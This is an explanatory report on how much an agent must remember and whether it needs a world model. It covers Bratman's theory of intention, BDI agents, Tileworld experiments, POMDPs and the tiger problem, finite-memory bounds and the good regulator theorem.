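A creature that faces the same choice every month can save itself trouble with a *policy*, an open-ended plan for a type of situation, such as visiting on the first Friday of each month. The most complex creatures also have *self-governing policies*, which manage their other plans and desires. These policies determine which considerations count in deliberation, and how much. Millgram compares them to a hiring committee's decision to weigh a candidate's research area heavily and ignore the candidate's rank.

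### What an intention does

Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote Bratman's comparison of a desire with an intention. His desire to play basketball this afternoon is "merely a potential influencer" of what he does, because it competes with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

The woman's intention to visit her sister therefore persists from Monday to Friday unless something prompts her to reconsider. It also rules out options that conflict with it. She can rationally want both to see her sister on Friday and to go to a concert that evening, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both. When a friend offers her a concert ticket, she can therefore refuse without comparing the two evenings again.

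Once she intends to visit her sister, she also has to work out how to get there. If she decides to take the train, she then has to decide when to buy a ticket. A desire alone would not require this, because she can want to visit her sister for years without planning a trip.

### When reconsidering has a cost

Real agents lack the unlimited time and computing power they would need to work out the best action afresh at every moment. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, adds that agents like us also need to coordinate. For example, a sister expecting a visit can buy food for two only if she can rely on the visit happening.

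Suppose a delivery robot loses 2 points' worth of time whenever it stops to recompute its route. In each minute there is a probability *q* that a road closes and makes its route the wrong one. From the next minute on, the robot loses 4 points a minute until it recomputes. If it recomputes every *n* minutes, its average loss per minute is

2/n + (4/n) × Σₖ [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ], with *k* running from 0 to n − 1

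The first term is the loss from thinking, and the second is the loss from following an outdated route. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the route is outdated after *k* minutes.

| The robot recomputes | Average loss if q = 1% | Average loss if q = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every minute | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Every 3 minutes | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| Every 100 minutes | 1.48 | 3.62 |

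The best interval between route recomputations is ten minutes when roads seldom close and three minutes when they close often. A robot that recomputes its route every minute does not need to store it from one minute to the next, but one that recomputes every ten minutes does, and the stored route functions as an intention.

The robot would do even better if it could check whether its route still worked without losing points. It would then recompute only after a closure, and would lose an average of 0.02 points a minute in the slow world and 0.2 in the fast one.

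The schedule that works best on average will sometimes leave the robot on a closed road that it would have avoided by thinking again. People's habits of reconsideration have the same drawback. Bratman emphasises that people often stick to an intention out of habit, without considering whether to reconsider it. He argues that we should judge such cases partly by the consequences of the habit, not only by those of the single choice. This resembles rule-based ethics, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused of "rule-worship" for telling people to follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman restricts his proposal to avoid a similar problem. A good habit can explain why it was reasonable for someone not to reopen a question, but it doesn't follow that she should stick to her plan after reopening the question and finding a better plan.

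People sometimes drop a plan without reconsidering it. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account of stability needs an additional norm, which he calls plasticity, for these cases.

### The belief-desire-intention program

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists turned Bratman's theory into a design for programs, the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architecture. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of air traffic control to explain why a program might need all three components.

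The program needs stored beliefs because it cannot observe everything at once; it receives wind readings only from some aircraft at some times. It also needs information about its objectives, but it could generate this when needed instead of storing it. Beliefs and desires are enough to choose a course of action, but the wind may change while the aircraft are following it. Under classical decision theory, the program would choose again after every change, which may take too long. An ordinary computer program would run to the end regardless. To reconsider only some of the time, the program has to store its current choice, which Rao and Georgeff call its intentions.

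After setting its initial beliefs, desires and intentions, the program repeats these steps:

1. Read the queue of new events and generate a list of options.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, perform it.
5. Add any new external events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has achieved.
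7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

In the agent loop, beliefs, desires and intentions are parts of the memory state. Compatibility checks limit what the program can add to each part, so an existing intention can exclude a new one.

This program is too slow for practical use because it relies on logical proofs that a computer cannot always complete. Rao and Georgeff therefore describe a simpler system with a library of ready-made plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. If a parcel arrives for the third floor, a robot might adopt a plan whose precondition is that the lift is working. When the robot reaches the subgoal "get through the door", it looks for a plan for doors and places that plan on top of the first one. An intention is a stack of such plans, so the robot can commit to a delivery before it has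 worked out every step.

Designers can also choose how firmly an agent commits. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitment. A *single-minded* agent accepts changes in its beliefs and drops its commitment if the new beliefs require it. An *open-minded* agent may also drop a commitment because its desires have changed.

Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, OASIS, was in trials at Sydney airport when they wrote about it. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and one that determined the landing order. The ordering agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its chosen order until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still meet their times, it did not recalculate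 the order, even though a better one might have become available.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested commitment in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes that appear and disappear. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Later researchers usually summarise the results as showing that bold agents do better when the world changes slowly and cautious agents do better when it changes fast.

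Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. Her agents also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and they earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. They used *filtering*, meaning they tended to ignore new options that conflicted with goals they had already adopted. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

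More committed agents tended to score higher. Pollack compared the most and least committed agents at each rate of change using the *t*-statistic, which measures the difference between two average scores relative to how much the scores vary.

| Rate of change | *t* for most versus least committed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 7.00 |
| 40 | 3.16 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 |

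The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is usually time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the time saved by filtering becomes more valuable. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good opportunity. Making an agent more committed stopped improving its score beyond a certain point, and making it less committed eventually stopped lowering it.

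Pollack presents her results as replicating and extending Kinny and Georgeff's, but in her experiment the most committed agent never did worse on average than the least committed one, even in the fastest world. This may be because her agents had more to deliberate about, so reconsidering took them longer. The delivery robot illustrates how this could matter. When the penalty for recomputing is 2 points and roads close often, the robot that recomputes every minute loses less than the one that recomputes every hundred minutes. With a 5-point penalty, the first would lose 5 points a minute and the second about 3.65. Whether an agent should be bold or cautious therefore depends on more than how fast the world changes.

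### Could a disposition do the same work?

These results show that sticking with a choice can be beneficial, but an agent might do so without a separate kind of mental state, through a reliable disposition to carry on with whatever it has chosen. For instance, each choice might strengthen the desire that led to it, so that this desire continues to outweigh others. Bratman's own view that habit often keeps people from reconsidering seems to allow for this. Millgram, too, regards the tendency to act on earlier decisions without further reason as a structural feature of creatures whose lives extend through time.

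One reply is that a disposition to stick with a choice requires a record of the choice. Millgram gives the example of a driver who can take either of two highways to San Francisco and whose values do not favour one over the other. If she chose Highway 280 this morning, something has to make her take 280 instead of 101 this afternoon. Her beliefs about the roads and her desire to arrive cannot do this, because they would be the same if she had chosen 101. As with the lamp in the corridor, two possible choices require at least two distinguishable states, either in the agent or, like the chalk marks, outside it.

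This shows that the agent has to store its choice, but the record could still be an extra-strong desire for Highway 280. The better reply is that an intention does more than persist. Suppose the woman has a strengthened desire to visit her sister and a friend offers her a concert ticket. The desire may outweigh the concert, but she has to compare the two, and she has to make a new comparison with every new offer. An intention to visit her sister would remove the concert from consideration. If her train is then cancelled, the intention also gives her a reason to find another way to get there, so she looks for a bus. A mere disposition to carry on with the chosen action would not lead her to look for an alternative.

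A critic could add more dispositions to the strengthened desire, so that it also excludes rival options and prompts a search for means. But it would then do everything that Bratman says an intention does. Rao and Georgeff similarly say that a program can fit a description in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without having a separate data structure for each. They prefer separate structures because these should make a program easier to build and check, and help it communicate with people and other programs. The objection therefore defeats the claim that an intention has to be a separate component of the agent, but not the claim that a limited agent gains from storing its choices and using them in the ways Bratman describes.

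### When no plan fits

Bratman's later work uses self-governing policies to explain what makes a desire or an action truly someone's own. On his account, these policies help make someone the same person over time, and a desire is fully her own if one of them supports it. Millgram treats this as the best version of the widely shared view that an agent is a unified whole organised around consistent long-term policies, but he thinks that view is wrong about people.

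He describes humans as *serial hyperspecializers*. We adapt to a niche, such as a profession, by learning its standards and ways of deliberating, but we may eventually have to leave it for another. Plans and policies work well within a niche because much of it stays the same, but they are of little use when something unforeseen happens.

Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to follow his doctoral supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when he makes life choices, and to keep politics out of his career decisions. These policies are sensible in an ordinary career. Then he loses the right to hold an academic job and hears outlandish rumours about what is happening to arrested Jews. His supervisor assures him that times will get better. He now needs to change what he counts as a reason, but following his policies means disregarding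 the evidence that should change his mind. Millgram concludes that an account of agency based only on plans and policies is at most half of the theory we need. People also need ways of coping with what they could not anticipate, and their agency is often *segmented*, with different standards in different periods of their lives.

He also questions whether a policy speaks for me just because it holds me together over time. A book's cover holds it together, but what is printed on the cover may not be what the book says. Someone might also spend years working out policies for spending a fortune she never expects to have. These policies would persist and connect the periods of her life, but she could know that they were only a fantasy.

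A defender of Bratman can reply, as Millgram himself notes, that Bratman models one form of agency and does not claim that every agent must fit it. Plans can also be partial and open to revision, and an open-minded agent drops its commitments when its beliefs or desires change. This answers part of the objection, but the professor's policies affect which changes he takes seriously. A more general policy, such as asking people outside his usual circle for advice whenever his life changes drastically, might help him notice the danger, but it would not settle what he should care about once his career was gone.

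Millgram agrees that plans make sense within a niche, so his objection leaves the case for storing intentions there intact. But it limits what we can learn about human planning from the Tileworld experiments, because even in Pollack's fastest world the changes were of familiar kinds, such as holes appearing or disappearing, and the scoring rules never changed.

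## How much must an agent remember to act as well as possible?

A robot that stores a lamp's colour does better at a junction because of how the corridor works, and one that stores its route does better because roads seldom close. We can start from the task, rather than from what an agent can store, and ask how much any agent must remember to do as well as one that remembers everything.

### Acting when part of the world is hidden

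Researchers usually study this question with a model called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the agent's action, not on how the world got into that state. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six things:

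- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that action *a* turns state *s* into state s′
- the reward R(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*
- a set of observations, Ω
- the probability O(s′, a, o) of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state s′

They give the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and mistakes T-junctions for L-junctions. A reflex robot would take the same action wherever the building looked the same. Unlike in the corridor, some randomness can help, because a fixed rule may send it round the same loop forever, but the robot needs memory to do really well.

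It might remember only where it most probably is, but then it would not know how sure to be. A robot that is 99% sure of its floor should get on with its delivery, while one that is 51% sure may do better to look for a sign. A *belief state*, b, therefore gives a probability for every state of the world. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

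The sum is the probability that the action has led to s′. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the observation in s′, then divides by the denominator so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of these three. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays put if there is no square in that direction. After one attempt to move east, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If the agent doesn't see the goal, it rules out the third square and rescales the others, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.74.

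The belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for choosing actions, which means the rest of the history would not help the agent choose better. Suppose two histories lead to the same belief state b. Any action a then has the same expected reward, Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), after either history. Each observation that could follow the action is also as likely after one history as after the other, and it leads to the same new belief state. The same way of choosing later actions therefore has the same expected future reward after both histories, so an action that is best after one is also best after the other.

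### The tiger problem

In a well-known example from the same paper, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the door with the tiger subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1. It then hears the tiger on the left or on the right, and the side is correct 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random and the problem starts again.

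If the agent opens a door without listening, it can expect (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose it listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is there becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and the expected payoff for opening the right-hand door is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

The agent would probably find the reward, but the penalty for finding the tiger is so large that the agent should not open the door yet. If it listens again and gets the same report, the probability of finding the reward rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected value of opening the door rises to about +6.7.

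Now suppose it has heard the tiger *L* times on the left and *R* times on the right. The odds that the tiger is on the left are

(0.85ᴸ × 0.15ᴿ) / (0.15ᴸ × 0.85ᴿ) = (17/3)ᴸ⁻ᴿ

Only the difference between the two counts matters. An agent that has heard "left, right, left, left" should have the same belief as one that has heard "left, left".

The agent still needs a rule for how large the difference must be before it opens a door. The table compares rules with different thresholds. The last column gives the total for one round divided by the number of steps. Each report counts as one step, and so does opening the door.

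| Open at a difference of | Chance of being right | Payoff from opening | Average number of reports | Total for the round | Average per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

An agent that will face only one pair of doors, and has no reason to hurry, should wait for a difference of three. If it will face one pair after another, it earns more per step by opening at two, because it gets to the next reward sooner. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for an agent that plays indefinitely and discounts later rewards, and found that it should also open at two.

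### A counter instead of a belief state

A belief state can take infinitely many values, but an agent that follows this rule needs to distinguish only five situations.

| Left reports minus right reports | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the tiger is on the left | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Action | Open left | Listen | Listen | Listen | Open right |

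The agent can therefore replace its belief state with a counter that goes up or down by one after each report and returns to zero after the agent opens a door. This counter is a *finite-state controller*, an agent with a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them. Kaelbling and colleagues found it automatically by solving the problem over belief states and then grouping beliefs that have the same best course of action. The counter stores no probabilities because the designers did the Bayesian calculation in advance.

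An agent with five states can still do worse than the counter. For example, it could open a door as soon as two reports *in a row* agree. This also takes five states: one for the start, two for the latest report and two for opening a door. But the agent treats "left, right, right" like "right, right", although the probability that the tiger is on the right is only 0.85 after the longer sequence. It earns about 0.67 per step, compared with 1.08 for the counter.

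A small change in a task can also greatly increase the memory an agent needs. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is correct only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a difference of five, so the counter needs eleven states. They know of no general way to predict the size of the best controller from the size of the problem. For some problems no finite controller is optimal, and an agent with limited memory can only come close.

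### When a smaller summary loses nothing

A belief state has another disadvantage besides its size. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent must know exactly how its environment works to compute one, so an agent that is still learning this can't use one.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, set out more general conditions. They call a summary of the history an *information state* if it meets two of them:

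1. Given the summary and an action, the rest of the history would not improve the agent's estimate of the next reward.
2. Given the summary and an action, the rest of the history would not improve its prediction of the next *summary*.

An agent that plans with such a summary can provably do as well as one that plans with its full history. The belief state meets both conditions, but for some tasks a much smaller summary does too.

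One example is a machine that wears out. At each step, the operator can run it or pay to inspect it, and after an inspection can repair or replace it. The operator cannot see the machine's condition while it is running. It is enough to remember the machine's condition after the last inspection and how long ago that was, instead of a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible condition. The operator can keep track of these two facts without knowing how fast the machine wears out, and can use them to learn by trial and error when to inspect it.

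In another example, the state has two parts, and the second affects neither the reward nor the first part. The agent can ignore the second part, even if that leaves it unable to predict most of what it will see. A robot in a room with a television needs no information about the programme if all its rewards come from sweeping the floor. This is why the second condition is about the next summary and not the next observation.

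The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the tiger counter shows. A counter with no upper limit is an information state. The five-state counter is not, because the conditions have to hold after every possible history, including one in which the agent has kept listening until the difference reached three. Opening the door would then be worth 9.4, but a counter that stops at two would give the agent an estimate of 6.7. An agent that follows the rule never reaches that history, so it still acts as well as possible with the five-state counter.

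### How much an imperfect summary costs

Most practical summaries meet these conditions only roughly. Subramanian and colleagues define an *approximate information state* by two error limits. The agent's estimate of the next reward may be wrong by at most ε, and its predicted probabilities for the next summary may differ from the true ones by at most δ. If both limits are constant over a task of *T* steps, an agent that plans with the summary loses at most

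2 × [Tε + (T − 1)ρδ]

compared with an agent that uses its full history. The factor ρ measures how much a wrong prediction can matter. If δ is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities, ρ is half the gap between the best and worst values that a summary can have.

In a task of ten steps where ε is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the best and worst summaries differ in value by 10, ρ is 5 and the agent loses at most 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 3.8. It may lose much less, since the bound allows for the worst errors at every step. Such a summary is useful mainly because an agent can learn it from data, by training a network to reduce both errors, without first knowing how the environment works.

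*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) uses the same theory to bound the loss from a common shortcut, acting on an estimate of the hidden state as if it were certain. For some tasks the shortcut does no harm. Subramanian and colleagues note that when a system is linear, its noise follows a bell curve and the penalty for an error grows with its square, the average estimate is an information state, so the agent can forget how uncertain it is. With the tiger, the shortcut would fail badly, because the agent would open a door after the first report.

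These bounds limit how much an agent *can* lose. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a bound on how much every agent with *B* bits of memory *must* lose. They look for belief states that the agent cannot afford to confuse. A *decision witness* sorts these into *N* groups, such that each group calls for a different action under the same observation, and any other action costs at least η. The loss is then at least

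γᵗ × η × P(E) × [H(Θ | Y) − I(Θ; Z | Y) − 1] / log₂ N

or zero if this is negative. P(E) is the probability that the agent is in one of these groups at time *t*, and γᵗ discounts the loss to the present. H(Θ | Y) measures how uncertain the group, Θ, still is after the current observation, Y. The term I(Θ; Z | Y) is the part of this uncertainty that the best memory of *B* bits could remove.

We can apply this bound to the corridor with eight lamp colours and eight exits. If we ignore discounting and set the reward to 1, η is also 1. The junction reveals nothing about the colour, so the uncertainty is three bits, and one bit of memory removes at most one of them. The bound is (3 − 1 − 1)/3, so a robot with one bit must lose at least a third of the reward. This is correct but weak, since such a robot actually loses three quarters. For two colours and no memory, the bound is zero, although the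 robot takes the wrong exit half the time.

The weakness comes from Fano's inequality, a general result about guessing from incomplete information. Kutay and colleagues show that counting gives an exact answer in a simpler case. An object moves at random around a ring of *K* positions, and the agent earns 1 each time it names the right one. With probability *q*, a sensor gives the object's position. Otherwise it gives only how far the object has just moved, which is useless to an agent that has forgotten where the object was. If the sensor is always accurate and the number of memory states divides *K* evenly, the smallest possible loss is

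γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

With eight positions, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent with enough memory earns 10 in total. An agent with one bit of memory earns about 3.4 less, one with two bits earns 2.25 less, and one with three bits loses nothing. The last factor has the same form as the robot's chance of failure in the corridor.

Kutay and colleagues also designed a method, RECAP, for choosing what to keep. It stores one of a small set of typical belief states and moves to a nearby one after each step. It chooses the set to avoid merging beliefs that call for different actions. They tested it with two to four bits of memory on 11 small benchmark problems. On five of these, its average reward matched, to two decimal places, that of a planner with the full belief state. On the *shuttle* problem, RECAP earned 32.94 with three bits, while an agent that used the same memory to store its most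 recent observations earned nothing.

A few bits were not always enough. On the problem *4x5x2*, RECAP earned 0.60 with four bits, while using the full belief state earned 2.08. The results also depend on the designer knowing how each problem works, because RECAP uses that knowledge to choose its typical beliefs and to move between them.

### Models that only need to get the values right

An agent that plans also stores a model, and we can ask how accurate it has to be. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited resources should not try to model everything. Planning methods repeatedly apply a *Bellman update*, which works out the value of a state from the next reward and the values of the states that may follow:

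(𝒯v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here *v* assigns a value to each state, and a policy chooses the action. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every update that uses a policy and a value function from that set.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about what will happen. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or to one worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 5 gives the same average and therefore the same update. Planning with this model does no harm as long as those values stay the same. But if the better state becomes worth 2, the true average falls to 1, while the model still predicts a state worth 5.

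Grimm argues that this principle helps explain the success of several systems that learn a model for planning, including the game-playing program MuZero. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), classical methods ignore how the agent will use its model, so they may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment. Each policy or value function added to the chosen set gives the model another condition to meet, so the model can leave out less.

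### Learning to keep the wrong things

An agent that learns its own representation needs some signal about what to keep. One common approach trains the agent to preserve mutual information, for instance between its present and future states. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked whether the resulting representations contain enough information to learn and express the best policy. They proved that two of the popular objectives they studied can produce insufficient representations under mild assumptions, and experiments in a simulated game with visual observations supported this.

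An objective of this kind can fail in the corridor. Suppose we train the robot's memory to keep whatever helps to work out, from two successive observations, which action the robot took between them. This should make the robot attend to what it can control. The lamp's colour never helps with this task, because the robot moves forward under either lamp, and after the junction the view shows which way it turned. The robot could therefore score perfectly in training and still forget the lamp, and it would then find the reward only half the time.

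Such training can still be useful, since a representation that leaves out irrelevant detail can speed up learning. But a high score on the training objective is evidence that the agent has kept what it needs only if someone has shown that the objective guarantees this.

### When the task changes

If the penalty for opening the wrong door rises tenfold to 1,000, opening a door has an expected payoff of about −20.5 at a difference of two and about +4.5 at a difference of three. The five-state counter cannot store a difference of three, so no new rule for choosing actions would let it use the extra evidence. An agent with a belief state can keep the same memory and change only the probability threshold for opening a door, because the Bayesian update does not depend on rewards.

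A belief state is sufficient for any reward that depends on the states in the agent's model, but not for rewards that depend on something the model leaves out. For example, an agent that earned a bonus for remembering whether its *first* report was "left" or "right" could not work out the answer from the probability that the tiger is on the left. The designer would have to include the first report in the state of the world.

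If the agent is uncertain about the environment, a summary that would otherwise be enough may also no longer be enough. Suppose listening is either 85% or 65% accurate, with equal probability, and the accuracy never changes. The agent then needs to remember how many reports of "left" and of "right" it has heard, not just the difference between the two counts. After two reports of "left" and none of "right", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.89. After six of "left" and four of "right", it is only 0.80, because so much disagreement makes the lower accuracy more likely.

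*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) handles this type of problem with a single controller for a whole set of possible environments. To choose the controller's size, the method estimates how much memory several sampled environments need and takes the largest estimate at each point. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can be too small. For the two levels of accuracy, it would give eleven states, which is enough to store the difference between the counts at either level. To tell which level it faces, an agent must also record how often the reports disagreed, and eleven states are too few for both.

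Any ranking of agents by whether they remember enough therefore depends on the task. An agent that keeps only the previous camera image remembers enough to recognise brake lights but not enough for the corridor, and the reverse is true of an agent that keeps only the lamp's colour. We can rank two agents for all tasks only in special cases. If the state of one agent's memory always determines the state of the other's, as a full history determines a belief state, then the agent with the more detailed memory can copy anything the other does. An agent that must handle many tasks has to keep every distinction that any of them requires, but whether it then needs a world model is a separate question.

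## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a capable agent could do without a world model, and he built robots to make his case. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. In a more conventional design, a robot's units pass representations to one another. One unit might interpret the camera image, another update a map and another plan a route. Brooks instead divided his robots into activities that ran in parallel, each with its own connection to the world. Jordanous (2020) describes these activities as independent layers of reactive behaviour. One layer might turn the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander.

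Brooks advised using the world as its own model. A robot built this way has no map to correct when somebody moves a chair. It senses the chair when it gets close and turns away.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued along similar lines in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the example of James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, passing representations from one step to the next. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van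 Gelder thought "representation" was the wrong word for this relation.

His conclusion about representation is open to doubt. The angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed, has the function of doing so, and controls the valve, so it is about as plausibly a representation as the bend of a thermostat's strip. But even if the angle represents the speed, the governor has no world model, because nothing in it represents what would happen if the valve closed further. The governor is therefore better evidence that control doesn't require a world model than that it doesn't require representation.

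How people describe a simple system is weak evidence of whether it contains a model of its world. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, a researcher, observes that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its world and using it to make decisions. However, the models they write down for the bacterium are simple dynamical systems, much like the equations for a governor.

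### Absent and abstract things

Brooks's robots and Watt's governor are in constant contact with whatever they respond to. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that other problems are *representation-hungry*. Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as next year's holiday. Others require an agent to treat physically dissimilar things alike. For example, a thief has to recognize a stamp, a ring and a violin as valuable, and no simple sensor responds to all three while ignoring the junk around them.

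The corridor with the lamp is a small problem of the first kind. The robot needs some lasting trace of the lamp, but an opponent can reply that chalk on the floor could provide it. Even if the trace is a switch inside the robot, the opponent can deny that the switch represents the lamp. Someone who denies that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed has little reason to treat the switch differently just because the lamp is now out of sight.

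This answer works better for the lamp than for the holiday, because a person choosing between two holidays has to compare events that have not happened and so have left no trace. Clark and Toribio's argument is plausible in the holiday case, but it rests partly on our failure to imagine another way to make the comparison, so a proof would be more convincing.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the statement in their paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought the result also applied to the brain, which would have to model its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator.

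In their proof, the system is in some state S, and the regulator makes a response R with probability p(R | S). The state and the response together determine the outcome:

Z = ψ(R, S)

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy, H(Z). They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this has a fixed response R to each state S, so that R = h(S) for some function *h*.

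To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. It could shift some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the alternatives lead to the same outcome. Using just one of those responses would not change the entropy, and the simplest optimal regulator does this in every state.

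*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. The table shows the outcome of each response.

| | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| Response r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| Response r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

A regulator that uses r₂ in s₂ and r₃ in s₃, but tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in s₁, gets z₁ five times in six and z₃ otherwise, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If it always uses r₁ in s₁, it gets z₁ every time and the entropy falls to zero. It could then toss a coin between r₂ and r₃ in s₂ without raising the entropy, because both lead to z₁. Conant and Ashby accept that a regulator with this harmless coin toss is optimal without being a model in their sense, but they call it unnecessarily complex.

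The theorem is correct, but "model" here means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response. If one response led to z₁ in every state, a regulator that always made that response would count as a model, even though it would ignore the system. In this report's terms, R = h(S) describes a reflex agent that can see the whole state. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a good regulator predicts anything.

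Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The temperature hardly varies, so by this standard the thermostat is a good regulator.

### Storing information before knowing the goal

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby's proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. He replaces this with data X, from which the regulator can only estimate the state, and replaces low entropy with expected utility. As with belief states, the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way to any two sets of data that support the same probabilities for the state. (Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also allows the outcome to be partly random.)

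So far, this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it works out the probabilities. To show that it must store them, Wentworth makes the information arrive in two stages. First, the regulator sees X and stores a summary, M. Then it receives more information, Y, which determines what task it faces, and it has to choose a response using only M and Y.

Suppose the corridor robot passes an unreliable lamp and should then assign probability *p* to the reward being on the left. At the junction, a sign shows the price, *c* points, of a bet that pays 1 point if the reward is on the left. The robot should accept if *p* is greater than *c*. If the price is always 0.5, a robot with *p* = 0.6 and one with *p* = 0.9 should both accept, so one bit of memory is enough to record whether *p* is greater than 0.5. If the price is 0.75, the first robot should refuse, because it would lose 0.15 points on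 average, while the second should accept, because it would gain 0.15 on average. A robot that might see any price has to store *p* itself, because any two different values of *p* require different choices at a price between them.

Wentworth's general result follows the same pattern. He assumes that for any two different sets of probabilities, some value of Y gives a task in which the best responses differ. An optimal regulator must then represent the two sets differently in M. If M must also be as small as possible, the regulator represents data identically when they support the same probabilities. M therefore matches the correct probabilities one to one, although it may encode them in any form.

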